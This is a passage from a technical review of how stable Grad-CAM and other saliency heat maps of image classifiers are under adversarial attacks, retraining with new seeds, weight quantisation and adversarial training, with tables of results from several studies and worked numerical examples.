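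| Method | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | Inception v3 | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.102 | 0.232 | 0.255 | 0.111 |
| Contrast with the mean | 0.046 | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.115 |
| Contrast with the highest rival | 0.120 | 0.091 | 0.124 | 0.086 |
| Eigen-CAM | 0.072 | 0.068 | 0.051 | 0.173 |

The contrast with the mean reduces the difference by more than half on three networks but doesn't help on ConvNeXt. Resistance doesn't imply faithfulness, however, since Eigen-CAM also does well on those three networks even though it doesn't use the classes.

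On unaltered networks, the contrast with the mean gives almost the same map as Grad-CAM, with a mean squared difference below 0.001. *DiffGradCAM* presents this as an advantage, since the method can replace Grad-CAM without changing ordinary results. The maps probably match because the updates to the final layer's class weights sum to zero across classes during normal training. The average class weight therefore stays small, and subtracting the average logit changes little. Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, subtract the average over classes from Grad-CAM scores at each position, which is the same operation up to a constant factor.

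But a map that matches Grad-CAM can't explain an adversarial error any better than Grad-CAM does. To explain why VGG-16 chose "airliner" over "boxer", a map has to contrast those two classes, and the average of 999 other logits contains little information about either. The contrast with the highest rival comes closer to that comparison, and it differs much more from Grad-CAM, by about 0.09 on three of the networks. *DiffGradCAM* includes no experiments on adversarial images, so whether it helps there is an open question.

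The heron and boat network illustrates what such a map could contribute. Because the network has only two classes, all three versions of β are the other logit.

| Heron minus boat, before the ReLU | Top left | Bottom right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 1.50 | −0.80 | 0.70 |
| Perturbed image | 0.75 | −1.00 | −0.25 |
| Change | −0.75 | −0.20 | −0.95 |

Each total is the gap between the two logits. The bottom row correctly attributes most of the error to the top left, unlike the separate maps for heron and boat. The ReLU and the normalisation would hide this again, because removing the negative values leaves the top left as the only bright cell in both maps, and scaling each map separately then makes them identical.

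## Training the same network again

Most of the heat-map experiments described so far use one trained copy of each network and attack each image once. Chakraborty and colleagues call the shift consistent because it appeared in five networks. "Consistent" could also mean that the shift recurs across repeated attacks on the same network, or across separately trained copies of it. Evidence for one kind of consistency is weak evidence for the others, because the first varies the network, the second the attack run, and the third the training run.

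### What changes from run to run

Repeating an attack on one network leaves the parameters and the clean heat map unchanged, so only the perturbation can vary. FGSM involves no randomness, so a second run gives the same perturbation and the same map. PGD can start from random points, and Mądry and colleagues found that different starts produced nearly perpendicular perturbations. The resulting heat maps could still be similar, because very different pixel changes can have similar effects on a deep layer.

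Retraining can change much more. The random seed sets the initial weights and the order of the training images, so a network retrained with a different seed may have different maps before and after the attack, as well as a different perturbation. The possible change depends on how much of the network the researchers retrain. They may train every layer from scratch, adjust every layer of a pretrained network (fine-tuning), or retrain only the final layers.

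A different architecture adds further differences, such as the size of the grid that Grad-CAM enlarges.

Two training runs can also match in some respects and not in others. Suppose an attack moves a fifth of a map's heat from a heron to a boat in one network, and from the heron to the sky in another. The maps shift by the same amount but in different directions. The maps of the five face-recognition networks all shifted, but the amount and direction varied.

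### Two trainings of Inception v3

A useful baseline is how much the maps of clean images differ between two copies of a network trained separately. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) measured this on chest X-rays in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*. They fine-tuned Inception v3 twice to detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and twice to detect pneumonia, then used SSIM to compare each pair's maps of the same X-rays. The two copies performed about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.889 and 0.907 for pneumothorax and 0.936 and 0.940 for pneumonia. They also compared Inception v3 with a DenseNet-121.

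Arun and colleagues tested eight kinds of map and counted a mean SSIM above 0.5 as a pass. Grad-CAM failed on pneumothorax and passed on pneumonia, both when maps were compared between the two copies and when they were compared between architectures. The best method was XRAI, which scores whole regions of an image by adding up Integrated Gradients. SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image, was the least repeatable.

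The pass mark of 0.5 is arbitrary. The study's supplement contains a better baseline: the SSIM between maps of randomly paired X-rays from a single trained network, which Arun and colleagues computed for another test.

| Method and task | Different X-rays, one network | Same X-ray, two copies of Inception v3 | Same X-ray, Inception v3 and DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, pneumothorax | 0.435 | below 0.5 | below 0.5 |
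| Grad-CAM, pneumonia | 0.542 | above 0.5 | above 0.5 |
| XRAI, pneumothorax | 0.631 | 0.643 | 0.487 |
| XRAI, pneumonia | 0.646 | 0.836 | 0.754 |
| SmoothGrad, pneumothorax | 0.314 | 0.176 | above 0.176 |
| SmoothGrad, pneumonia | 0.315 | 0.270 | 0.184 |

On pneumonia, Grad-CAM could pass even if its maps of the same patient from two networks were no more alike than its maps of two different patients. Chest X-rays all have much the same layout, so even unrelated maps look fairly similar. XRAI passed on pneumothorax with a score of 0.643, barely above its score for unrelated X-rays. SmoothGrad's maps of two patients from one network were more alike than its maps of one patient from two networks, so they depended more on the training run than on the patient.

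In the face-recognition study, the average SSIM between clean and perturbed maps was about 0.50 at the strongest attack. Retraining alone gave Grad-CAM an SSIM below 0.5 on pneumothorax. The images and tasks differ, and SSIM depends on how the maps are scaled, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Still, retraining can evidently change a Grad-CAM map about as much as a fairly strong attack does.

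Arun and colleagues also compared pairs of networks trained to locate the disease. The outputs of two U-Nets trained to outline the collapsed lung had an SSIM of 0.976, and those of two RetinaNets trained to draw boxes around pneumonia had an SSIM of 0.802. These networks learn from marked locations, which pushes their outputs towards the same answer, while nothing in a classifier's training does this for its heat maps.

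Here too, the ranking of methods depends on the similarity measure. In an earlier short paper, *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020), Arun, Gaw and colleagues compared pneumonia maps by rank correlation and found that Grad-CAM's maps were the most similar across architectures. XRAI's maps were the most similar by SSIM. The short paper calls Grad-CAM "highly agnostic to model architecture", but reports considerable differences between the maps from two trainings of Inception v3 for every method it tested.

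Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, also retrained networks with different seeds, dropout rates or orders of the training data. They used Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, and asked whether a simple classifier could tell which of two networks had produced a map. If the classifier is right a share $M$ of the time, the consistency is

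$$C = 1 - 2\,|M - 0.5|$$

Consistency ranges from 1, when the classifier does no better than guessing, to 0, when it separates perfectly. For four small networks trained on handwritten digits from different seeds, the classifier was right 97% to 98% of the time for every pair, so consistency was only about 0.05. All four networks recognised around 99% of the digits. Across the whole study, average consistency was about 0.33 for deep networks and 0.94 for support vector machines, an older type of classifier whose training involves much less randomness.

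A consistency of 0.33 reflects how well a classifier can tell the networks' maps apart, not how much their highlighted regions overlap. If one network's maps were always very slightly brighter in one corner, a classifier could separate them perfectly from another's, although a person would see no difference. Watson and colleagues also use the classifier's accuracy on the maps it trained on, which can overstate how separable they are. Their result shows that retraining changes the maps in a way a classifier can recognise, but not that the change is large.

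### Retraining only the final layers

Maps vary much less when the convolutional layers stay fixed. In *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) trained new final layers for six pretrained networks to predict people's judgments of the authenticity of AI-generated images. They made ten variants of each network, with different random seeds and different splits of the 1,367 images, and compared the variants' Grad-CAM maps in pairs. The overlap in the table is the area that both maps highlight divided by the area that either highlights.

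| Network | Correlation between maps | Overlap of hottest 5% | Overlap of hottest 25% | Correlation between predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| VGG19 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| ResNet152 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Barlow Twins | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.90 |

Randomly placed regions would overlap by about 0.03 at 5% and 0.14 at 25%, so even DenseNet161's maps are far more alike than chance would make them. By these figures, EfficientNetB3 is the second least stable of the six, although the abstract singles it out as especially stable.

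Comparing the predictions of two copies of a network can't replace comparing their heat maps. The VGG variants have the least similar predictions but almost identical maps, while DenseNet161's variants have more similar predictions but the least similar maps.

The high correlations probably understate how much full retraining would change the maps. Apart from some feature maps that Re Depaolini and Hasson removed separately for each variant, all ten variants have the same activations, so the maps can differ only through the weights that Grad-CAM gives them:

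$$L_1 - L_2 = \sum_k \big(\alpha_{k,1} - \alpha_{k,2}\big)\, A^k$$

This is the difference before any ReLU. If the strongest feature maps all peak on the same object, almost any set of positive weights will produce a map that peaks there too. Re Depaolini and Hasson acknowledge that their result measures the stability of the final layers, not of the architecture. The different data splits, however, add some variation that a change of seed alone would not.

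The result is still relevant to the face-recognition study, because Chakraborty and colleagues also trained only the final layers. If they had trained their VGG16 or a ResNet again, the clean maps might have changed very little. The two trainings of Inception v3 on X-rays are a better guide to networks whose convolutional layers also change during training.

### Different architectures

Re Depaolini and Hasson found much weaker similarity between architectures. For each image, they averaged the ten maps from each network, which should remove most of the variation between variants, and compared the averages. The correlations were low to moderate and varied widely from image to image. DenseNet161, EfficientNetB3, ResNet152 and Barlow Twins tended to correlate positively with one another, while the two VGG networks produced different maps from the rest.

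One possible explanation is that the architectures rely on different parts of the image. The VGG networks apparently used different information, because they predicted authenticity almost entirely through image quality. But Grad-CAM may also suit some architectures better than others. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* found that the large gap in deletion scores between networks nearly disappeared when all of them were explained with RISE, so most of the gap came from the explanation methods.

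Similarity was also weak with a method other than Grad-CAM. Re Depaolini and Hasson also made maps by covering small patches of each image and measuring how the prediction changed. The correlations between architectures were near zero, except for 0.35 between the two VGG networks. These values aren't directly comparable with those for Grad-CAM, because the maps are much more detailed and a slight offset between two detailed maps can greatly reduce their correlation.

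### Rounding the weights

A network's Grad-CAM maps can also change without retraining. Quantisation stores the weights with fewer bits so that the network can run on small devices, and it usually lowers accuracy only slightly. *Same Predictions, Different Reasons* (Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman, 2026) compressed five networks, trained to tell pizza from steak or motorbikes from bicycles, from 32 bits to 8 and 4 bits. The table compares their maps before and after compression.

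| Network | Correlation, 8 bits | Correlation, 4 bits | Overlap of hottest 20%, 8 bits | Overlap of hottest 20%, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 0.982 | 0.958 | 0.882 | 0.778 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.977 | 0.975 | 0.881 | 0.876 |
| ResNet18 | 0.878 | 0.715 | 0.641 | 0.482 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.811 | 0.748 | 0.571 | 0.506 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.670 | 0.593 | 0.473 | 0.426 |

DenseNet161's maps barely changed under compression, although they were the least stable when Re Depaolini and Hasson retrained the final layers. An architecture's maps can therefore be stable under one kind of change and not under another, so a single score can't describe their stability. The two studies may also have mapped different layers of DenseNet161.

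A map can change without getting worse. The maps changed most on EfficientNet-B0, yet both scores improved slightly at 8 bits, with deletion falling from 0.591 to 0.565 and insertion rising from 0.835 to 0.874. The original and 8-bit maps differed considerably, but each was about equally good at marking the regions that mattered to its own version of the network.

Rabbi and colleagues also looked at images that the network classified correctly before compression and wrongly afterwards. The average correlations between the heat maps from before and after compression were negative, ranging from −0.626 to −0.051 at 8 bits, and the hottest areas overlapped by less than 0.12 in most cases. They conclude that these errors generally come with a shift to different visual evidence. The study doesn't specify which class the maps explain, but if both explain the same class, these results would be good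 support for explaining errors through shifts in heat maps.

With only two classes, drawing each map for the predicted class could by itself produce negative correlations. Training tends to push the final layer's two sets of weights in opposite directions. If they are exact opposites, the map for "steak" before the ReLU is the map for "pizza" with every sign reversed. For example, if four cells have values of 0.6, 0.2, −0.3 and −0.5 for "pizza", the "pizza" map after the ReLU is (0.6, 0.2, 0, 0) and the "steak" map is (0, 0, 0.3, 0.5). Their correlation is −0.77 and their hot areas don't overlap, although no activation has changed. A tiny change in the weights could switch an image close to the decision boundary from one map to the other.

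### Averages over many images

Heat-map patterns can be more stable over a whole dataset than in a single image. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) presents OSCAR, a method for testing whether a classifier relies on misleading cues, such as a person's gender when predicting hair colour. OSCAR divides each image into blocks, ranks the blocks by Grad-CAM heat, and takes each block's median rank over the test set. It then compares these median ranks across three networks: the classifier under test, a version trained on balanced data, and a network that predicts gender.

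Achara and colleagues retrained all three networks on photographs of faces, using several seeds. The correlations between the profiles were highly stable across seeds for both ResNet50 and Inception v3, though one variant of the measure was somewhat less stable. Architecture made a clearer difference than the seed did. In the main experiment, the correlation between the tested classifier and the gender network, after adjusting for the balanced network, was 0.96 for ResNet50 and 0.85 for Inception v3.

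This is consistent with the unstable maps of individual X-rays, because averaging reduces random variation. If the heat in one block varied randomly between images with a standard deviation of 0.2, its average over 1,000 images would have a standard deviation of only about 0.006. Stable correlations also don't guarantee stable profiles, since two profiles can change together and remain equally similar. The method requires pictures with roughly the same layout, such as cropped faces, and doesn't involve an attack. But researchers could use it to test whether attacks on faces typically move heat towards the same blocks in every training run, even if single images vary too much to show this.

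### How much of a shift comes from the attack?

To find out whether a shift recurs across training runs, researchers would have to train a network several times, attack every copy, and compare the shifts. A brief search found no study that does this. Lorenz and colleagues come closest. They use four attacks on several networks but don't mention training any network more than once.

An example with invented numbers shows what such a study would need to measure. Networks A and B have the same architecture but were trained with different random seeds. The heat in each map is split among the object, the background to its left and the background to its right. The difference between two maps is the share of heat that would have to move to turn one into the other. The last two rows are alternative outcomes for network B.

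| Invented heat map | Object | Left background | Right background |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, clean | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| B, clean | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| A, attacked | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| B, attacked, same direction as A | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| B, attacked, different direction | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

The clean maps of networks A and B differ by 0.15, and the attack moves A's map by 0.20. Network A's parameters didn't change between its two maps, so the perturbation caused the whole 0.20, and the 0.15 should not be subtracted from it. The 0.15 is still useful for judging the size of the shift. If both networks classify the clean image correctly, maps that differ by 0.15 are compatible with the same correct answer, and a shift of 0.20 is not much larger than that.

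We can't subtract the shift under random noise of equal strength from the attack's shift either. Suppose noise changes A's map to (0.48, 0.31, 0.21), a shift of 0.12. The attacked map then differs from the noisy one by 0.14, not the 0.08 that subtraction gives, because the noise and the attack move heat to different places.

The map shifts by 0.20 in both outcomes for network B, so the shift would look consistent either way in a study that reported only sizes. But the outcomes differ in direction. In one, heat moves from the object to the right background, as it does in A, and the cosine similarity between the two networks' shifts is 1. In the other, heat moves from the left background onto the object, and the cosine similarity is −0.5.

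With $S$ trainings and $R$ random starts of the attack for each, the same idea gives an exact breakdown for every image. Write $d_{s,r}$ for the attacked map minus the clean map, $\bar d_s$ for the average shift in training run $s$, and $\bar d$ for the average over all runs:

$$\frac{1}{SR}\sum_{s,r}\lVert d_{s,r}\rVert^2 = \lVert \bar d\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{S}\sum_s \lVert \bar d_s - \bar d\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{SR}\sum_{s,r}\lVert d_{s,r} - \bar d_s\rVert^2$$

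The terms on the right are the part of the shift common to all runs, the part that varies between trainings, and the part that varies between restarts of the attack. In the invented example, with one attack per network, the common part is 100% if B's shift has the same direction as A's and 25% if it has the example's other direction. Even if the shifts were unrelated, the common part would be about $1/(SR)$, which is 50% for two trainings with one attack each and 10% for ten, so two trainings are too few to establish much.

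When most of the heat is on the object, almost any disturbance will move some of it away in every training run, which could also explain a large common part. Repeating the breakdown with random noise would show how much of the common direction is specific to the attack.

The researchers would also have to compute every map for the same class and decide how to attack the second network. Reusing A's perturbation on B tests whether the same pixel changes have the same effect in both networks, while computing a new one for B tests whether attacks in general move the map in the same direction. A study like the face-recognition one could run both tests with fairly little compute because it retrains only the final layers, but its results might not hold for fully retrained networks.

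## Networks trained to resist perturbation

Ordinary retraining can change a network's heat maps by accident. Adversarial training changes the network on purpose, by replacing the usual loss with the loss under the worst perturbation within the limit ε:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} J(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

In practice, an attack such as PGD finds the perturbation δ for each training image. If a shift in the highlighted region causes adversarial errors, the Grad-CAM maps of a network that is harder to fool should shift less. *ANROT-HELANet* suggests this link before presenting its robust network, by showing aerial photographs of a fire, a flood and a traffic accident in which the region highlighted by Grad-CAM moves off the relevant area as ε grows.

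### An attack that moves pixels

Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, attack an image by shifting the positions of its pixels instead of changing their colours. Each pixel of the attacked image takes its colour from a slightly displaced point in the original, interpolated between the four nearest pixels. The attack looks for the displacements $f$ that minimise

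$$L_{\text{adv}}(x, f) + \tau\, L_{\text{flow}}(f)$$

The first term shrinks as the target class's logit overtakes the others. The second grows when neighbouring pixels move differently, so minimising it makes the picture bend smoothly. Limiting colour changes would make little sense here, because moving a sharp edge by one pixel can change some pixel values by a large amount. Xiao and colleagues instead tested visibility by showing 93 participants an original and its attacked version side by side for two seconds and asking which looked more realistic. Participants chose the attacked image 47% of the time, close to the 50% expected if they couldn't tell the two apart.

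Xiao and colleagues made three attacked images from one photograph of a bicycle, and a standard Inception v3 classified them as a goldfish, a Maltese dog and a tabby cat. The CAM map of the original highlights the bicycle, while the maps of the attacked images highlight three other regions, even though nearly 90% of the displacement fell on the bicycle each time. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the attack misleads the network's attention, but they don't specify which class each map explains. If they mapped the predicted class, the four maps explain four different classes, as with the heron and the boat. Comparing goldfish maps of the original and the image classified as a goldfish would have shown whether that attack moved the highlighted region.

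In their second example, Xiao and colleagues used three attacks that made the standard network classify an image of a cinema with a tower as "missile". They then gave the same attacked images to an adversarially trained Inception v3.

| Attack | Standard network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | "missile", tower highlighted | "cinema", building highlighted |
| Carlini–Wagner | "missile", tower highlighted | "cinema", building highlighted |
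| Spatial | "missile", tower highlighted | "missile", tower highlighted |

The Grad-CAM map highlights the building again only where the predicted label is again "cinema". This fits the idea that a robust network keeps relying on the right region, but it would also happen if each map showed the regions that support the predicted class. The comparison also uses only one photograph, and its perturbed versions were apparently computed against the standard network. FGSM and Carlini–Wagner perturbations computed against the robust network might have changed both its label and its map.

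A network's robustness depends on the attack. For example, on a ResNet-32 trained against PGD on CIFAR-10, FGSM succeeded on 22.8% of images and Carlini–Wagner on 21.4%, but the spatial attack succeeded on 49.2%.

### Sparser maps that are steadier under noise

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) used 1,000 images per dataset to measure the effect of adversarial training. They trained a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST (greyscale images of clothing), a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-18 on ImageNette, a set of ten easy ImageNet classes. They trained three versions of each network: one normally, one adversarially, and one adversarially with an added block that smooths its feature maps.

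The training perturbations were large for the first two datasets, with ε = 0.1 on a 0-to-1 scale, or about 25/255. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised accuracy under PGD from 4.8% to 54.3% but lowered clean accuracy from 90.9% to 80.5%. On ImageNette, with ε = 1/255, accuracy under PGD rose only from 1.6% to 12.2%, so the ImageNette network is hardly robust.

Bhusal and colleagues used input gradients and Integrated Gradients, always for the predicted class, on images that all three versions classified correctly. They measured sparsity with the Gini index, which is 0 when every pixel is equally important and approaches 1 when a single pixel has all the importance. For input stability, they added Gaussian noise too weak to change the prediction and compared the maps by SSIM. For output stability, they used a ratio called relative output stability (ROS):

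$$\mathrm{ROS} = \max_{x'} \frac{\left\lVert \dfrac{\phi(x)-\phi(x')}{\phi(x)} \right\rVert}{\max\big(\lVert z(x)-z(x')\rVert,\ c\big)}$$

Here $\phi$ is the heat map, $z$ the logits, $x'$ any nearby image with the same predicted class, and $c$ a small constant that prevents division by zero. A high value means the map can change a lot while the logits barely move, so lower is better. Each cell below gives the Gini index first and ROS second.

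| Dataset and method | Normal | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, input gradient | 0.54 / 11.03 | 0.74 / 13.12 | 0.73 / 11.77 |
| Fashion-MNIST, Integrated Gradients | 0.77 / 7.26 | 0.83 / 9.19 | 0.82 / 8.56 |
| CIFAR-10, input gradient | 0.49 / 2.33 | 0.68 / 2.55 | 0.67 / 2.54 |
| CIFAR-10, Integrated Gradients | 0.61 / 4.25 | 0.71 / 4.48 | 0.71 / 4.36 |
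| ImageNette, input gradient | 0.51 / 2.74 | 0.53 / 2.88 | 0.54 / 2.77 |
| ImageNette, Integrated Gradients | 0.63 / 5.56 | 0.66 / 5.60 | 0.67 / 5.57 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser in every row and steadier under noise on all three datasets. It also worsened ROS in every row, which Bhusal and colleagues present as a hidden drawback.

ROS can get worse even when the maps become more stable, because adversarial training makes the logits change less, which shrinks the denominator. For example, if a small perturbation changes a map by 30% and the logits by 1.0, the ratio is 0.3. If the same perturbation changes an adversarially trained network's map by 20% and its logits by 0.4, the ratio rises to 0.5 although the map changed less. The numerator can also inflate the ratio, because it divides the change at each pixel by that pixel's original value. Sparse maps have many values near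 zero, so tiny changes there count as large ones. Either effect could explain why SSIM improved while ROS got worse, but Bhusal and colleagues don't report the numerator and denominator separately.

The smoothing block blurs each feature map after the network's first block, mixes the blurred maps across channels, and adds the result to the originals. It kept nearly all of the added sparsity and made the maps even more stable under noise, most clearly on ImageNette. For input gradients, it reversed about 65% of the worsening in ROS on Fashion-MNIST and 79% on ImageNette, but only 5% on CIFAR-10. For Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10, the paper gives the ROS as 4.36 in one place and 4.16 in another. The first value would mean the block reversed half of the worsening, and the second would mean it reversed more than all of it.

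In a test that removed the highest-scoring pixels first, adversarial training raised the faithfulness of Integrated Gradients from 0.42 to 0.49 on CIFAR-10. On Fashion-MNIST, the score fell from 0.32 to 0.31, and to 0.28 with smoothing.

Bhusal and colleagues also asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate input-gradient maps for 20 images, without telling them which network had produced each map.

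| Judgement | Normal | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map gives enough information (1 to 5) | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust in the classification (1 to 5) | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Chosen as easiest to understand | 15% | 27% | 58% |

The students clearly preferred the cleaner maps, though a trust score of 3.14 is barely above the midpoint. Ratings like these measure how convincing a map looks, which may not match its accuracy. Online workers in Draelos and Carin's study, for example, preferred Grad-CAM's maps to more accurate ones.

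### Do these results cover Grad-CAM?

Bhusal and colleagues didn't test Grad-CAM, and their results may not apply to it. Much of the improvement in gradient maps comes from removing pixel-level noise, which Grad-CAM's coarse maps don't have.

Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022), in *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, compared nine kinds of attribution map on normal and adversarially trained versions of five ImageNet architectures. For each architecture, they used 2,000 clean photographs that both versions classified correctly. Adversarial training significantly improved how well gradient-based maps located the main object. It made no significant difference for CAM and Grad-CAM, whose maps looked alike for the two versions on most images. The study didn't include attacked images, so it doesn't show whether adversarial training makes Grad-CAM maps steadier under attack.

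The same study gives reason to be cautious about deletion and insertion tests. For every group of methods, adversarially trained networks scored better on deletion and normal networks scored better on insertion. Nourelahi and colleagues attribute this to confidence, which was about 1.8 times lower after adversarial training. When a network's confidence is low, the area under the curve is small regardless of what the map highlights, which improves the deletion score and worsens the insertion score.

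Gradient maps depend on how strong the training attack was. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) gives examples of medical scans for which networks trained at different strengths produce very different maps of the same image. *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2024) compares gradient maps with gaze maps, which record where people looked, but the overlap for the hottest 5% of pixels was 32% to 34% at every training strength and without adversarial training.

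### Texture and shape in the same place

Adversarial training also changes which patterns a network uses. Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested ResNet-18s on images with either texture or shape removed. They included a deliberately undertrained normal network to check that any difference wasn't just due to lower clean accuracy. The table gives the share of each network's correctly classified images that it still classified correctly after the change.

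| Change to the image | Normal | Undertrained | Trained against PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repainted in another style, Tiny ImageNet | 7.3% | 7.2% | 18.8% |
| Fine detail removed, Caltech-256 | 15.8% | 14.5% | 71.1% |
| Only fine detail kept, Caltech-256 | 16.5% | 17.6% | 3.6% |

Repainting an image destroys most of its texture but keeps the outlines. Zhang and Zhu also cut images into squares and shuffled them, which keeps texture but destroys shape. This usually reduced accuracy more for adversarially trained networks than for normally trained ones. The adversarially trained networks' SmoothGrad maps also followed the objects' outlines more closely. Zhang and Zhu conclude that these networks rely less on texture and more on shape.

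Zhang and Zhu note that the effect may depend on the attack used in training. Networks trained against Xiao and colleagues' spatial attack resisted PGD about as poorly as normal networks. Their saliency maps were also about as far apart on average as those of normal networks, and much farther apart than those of networks trained against PGD.

A heat map can't show a change from one pattern to another if both occupy the same place. Suppose a network's last layer has two feature maps, both active only where a heron stands in the image. The first responds to feathers, has a value of 4 and supports only "heron". The second responds to wood grain, has a value of 3 and supports only "boat". A perturbation that changes the values to 3 and 4 turns "heron" into "boat". The Grad-CAM maps for both classes, before and after the attack, each have one bright cell, on the heron, and are identical once normalised.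 Labelled feature maps, like the lamp and sofa detectors that Xu and colleagues tracked, could reveal such a change.

### Patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that attacks work by changing patterns that really do predict the label but mean nothing to people. With two classes labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, they call a feature $f$ useful if it correlates with the label, and robust if it still does after the worst allowed perturbation:

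$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\, f(x)\big] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta} y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature meets the first condition and fails the second. Ordinary training rewards only the first, so the network uses both kinds.

Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea by slightly perturbing every training image towards a wrong class and relabelling it as that class. A person would see, for example, a dog labelled "cat". They trained new networks on these images alone and tested them on ordinary images with the correct labels.

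| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards a class fixed by the true class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the strongest evidence. If every dog in the training set is labeled "cat", a network that learns what dogs look like will call ordinary dogs cats. The network in this row still reached 43.7% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, so it must have learned something from the perturbations that also occurs in unaltered pictures.

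Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as networks use features that people can't perceive, an explanation can't be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. A map centred on the heron can lead viewers to think that the network recognised a heron, when it may have used a pattern in the feathers that no one can see.

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't the only source of adversarial errors. Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fool one network but don't transfer to others, and a new network trained on them can't learn to classify ordinary images. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) call such cases adversarial bugs and measure how common they are. They trained four more copies of each attacked network from different seeds and checked whether the perturbation also changed the copies' average output. The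 table gives the share of successful PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 that changed this average by less than 10% of the usual difference in output between clean images of the two classes.

| ε | Normal ResNet50 | Adversarially trained ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | not reported |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | not reported |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | not reported | 24.5% |
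| 32/255 | not reported | 3.5% |

The 10% cut-off is arbitrary, and Crawford and colleagues think the two kinds of attack form a continuum. Still, most successful attacks on the normal network at 1/255, where people are least likely to notice the perturbation, depended on quirks of one training run. There is little reason to expect such a perturbation to move the heat map of a retrained copy in the same way.

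Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, object that non-robust features are useful only for the task that produced them. They trained networks without labels on images containing only non-robust features, then added a simple classifier. With one such method on Tiny ImageNet, non-robust features gave 7.4% of the accuracy obtained from ordinary images, compared with 77.5% for robust features. Li and colleagues therefore regard non-robust features as shortcuts. This finding is a good reason not to treat them as general properties of objects, but it hardly affects the argument about heat maps, since the classifiers in the heat-map experiments learned from labels and can use the shortcuts.

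Ilyas and colleagues report that ordinary training on a dataset they built from robust features alone produces a robust network. A second objection is that when Crawford and colleagues repeated this, the network's accuracy at ε = 8/255 was 2.0%, against 61.6% with adversarial training. They found that the network had gone back to using non-robust features, which suggests that robust and non-robust features are hard to separate. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) also argues that the two are entangled.

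The description "invisible to people" is also too strong for some attacks. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses an experiment in which people guessed the labels a machine had given to adversarial images. For most of the images, their accuracy was well above chance.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, offer superposition as a different explanation for adversarial examples. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and a change to one disturbs others. In toy models, Gorton and Lewis found that altering superposition changed robustness and that altering robustness changed superposition. In a ResNet18, they showed only that adversarial training affects superposition, which is weaker evidence that superposition causes the vulnerability. *Adversarial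 Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also links attacks to this overlap. On this account too, the interfering features could lie in the same part of the image.

### Are steadier maps evidence of robustness?

Training against attacks like PGD makes gradient maps steadier, mostly as a side effect. Steadier maps are poor evidence that a network is robust, because map stability and label stability can change independently.

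Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?*, trained CIFAR-10 networks with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalizes a network for giving clean and perturbed images different outputs. A weight α sets the strength of this penalty. They then tried to make one image's explanation map look like another's and measured the squared distance between the two maps.

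| α | Accuracy under attack | Distance before map attack (×10⁻⁷) | Distance after (×10⁻⁷) | Share of distance removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10.4 | 6.2 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 23.6% | 16.6 | 10.6 | 36% |
| 10 | 34.9% | 18.6 | 11.6 | 38% |

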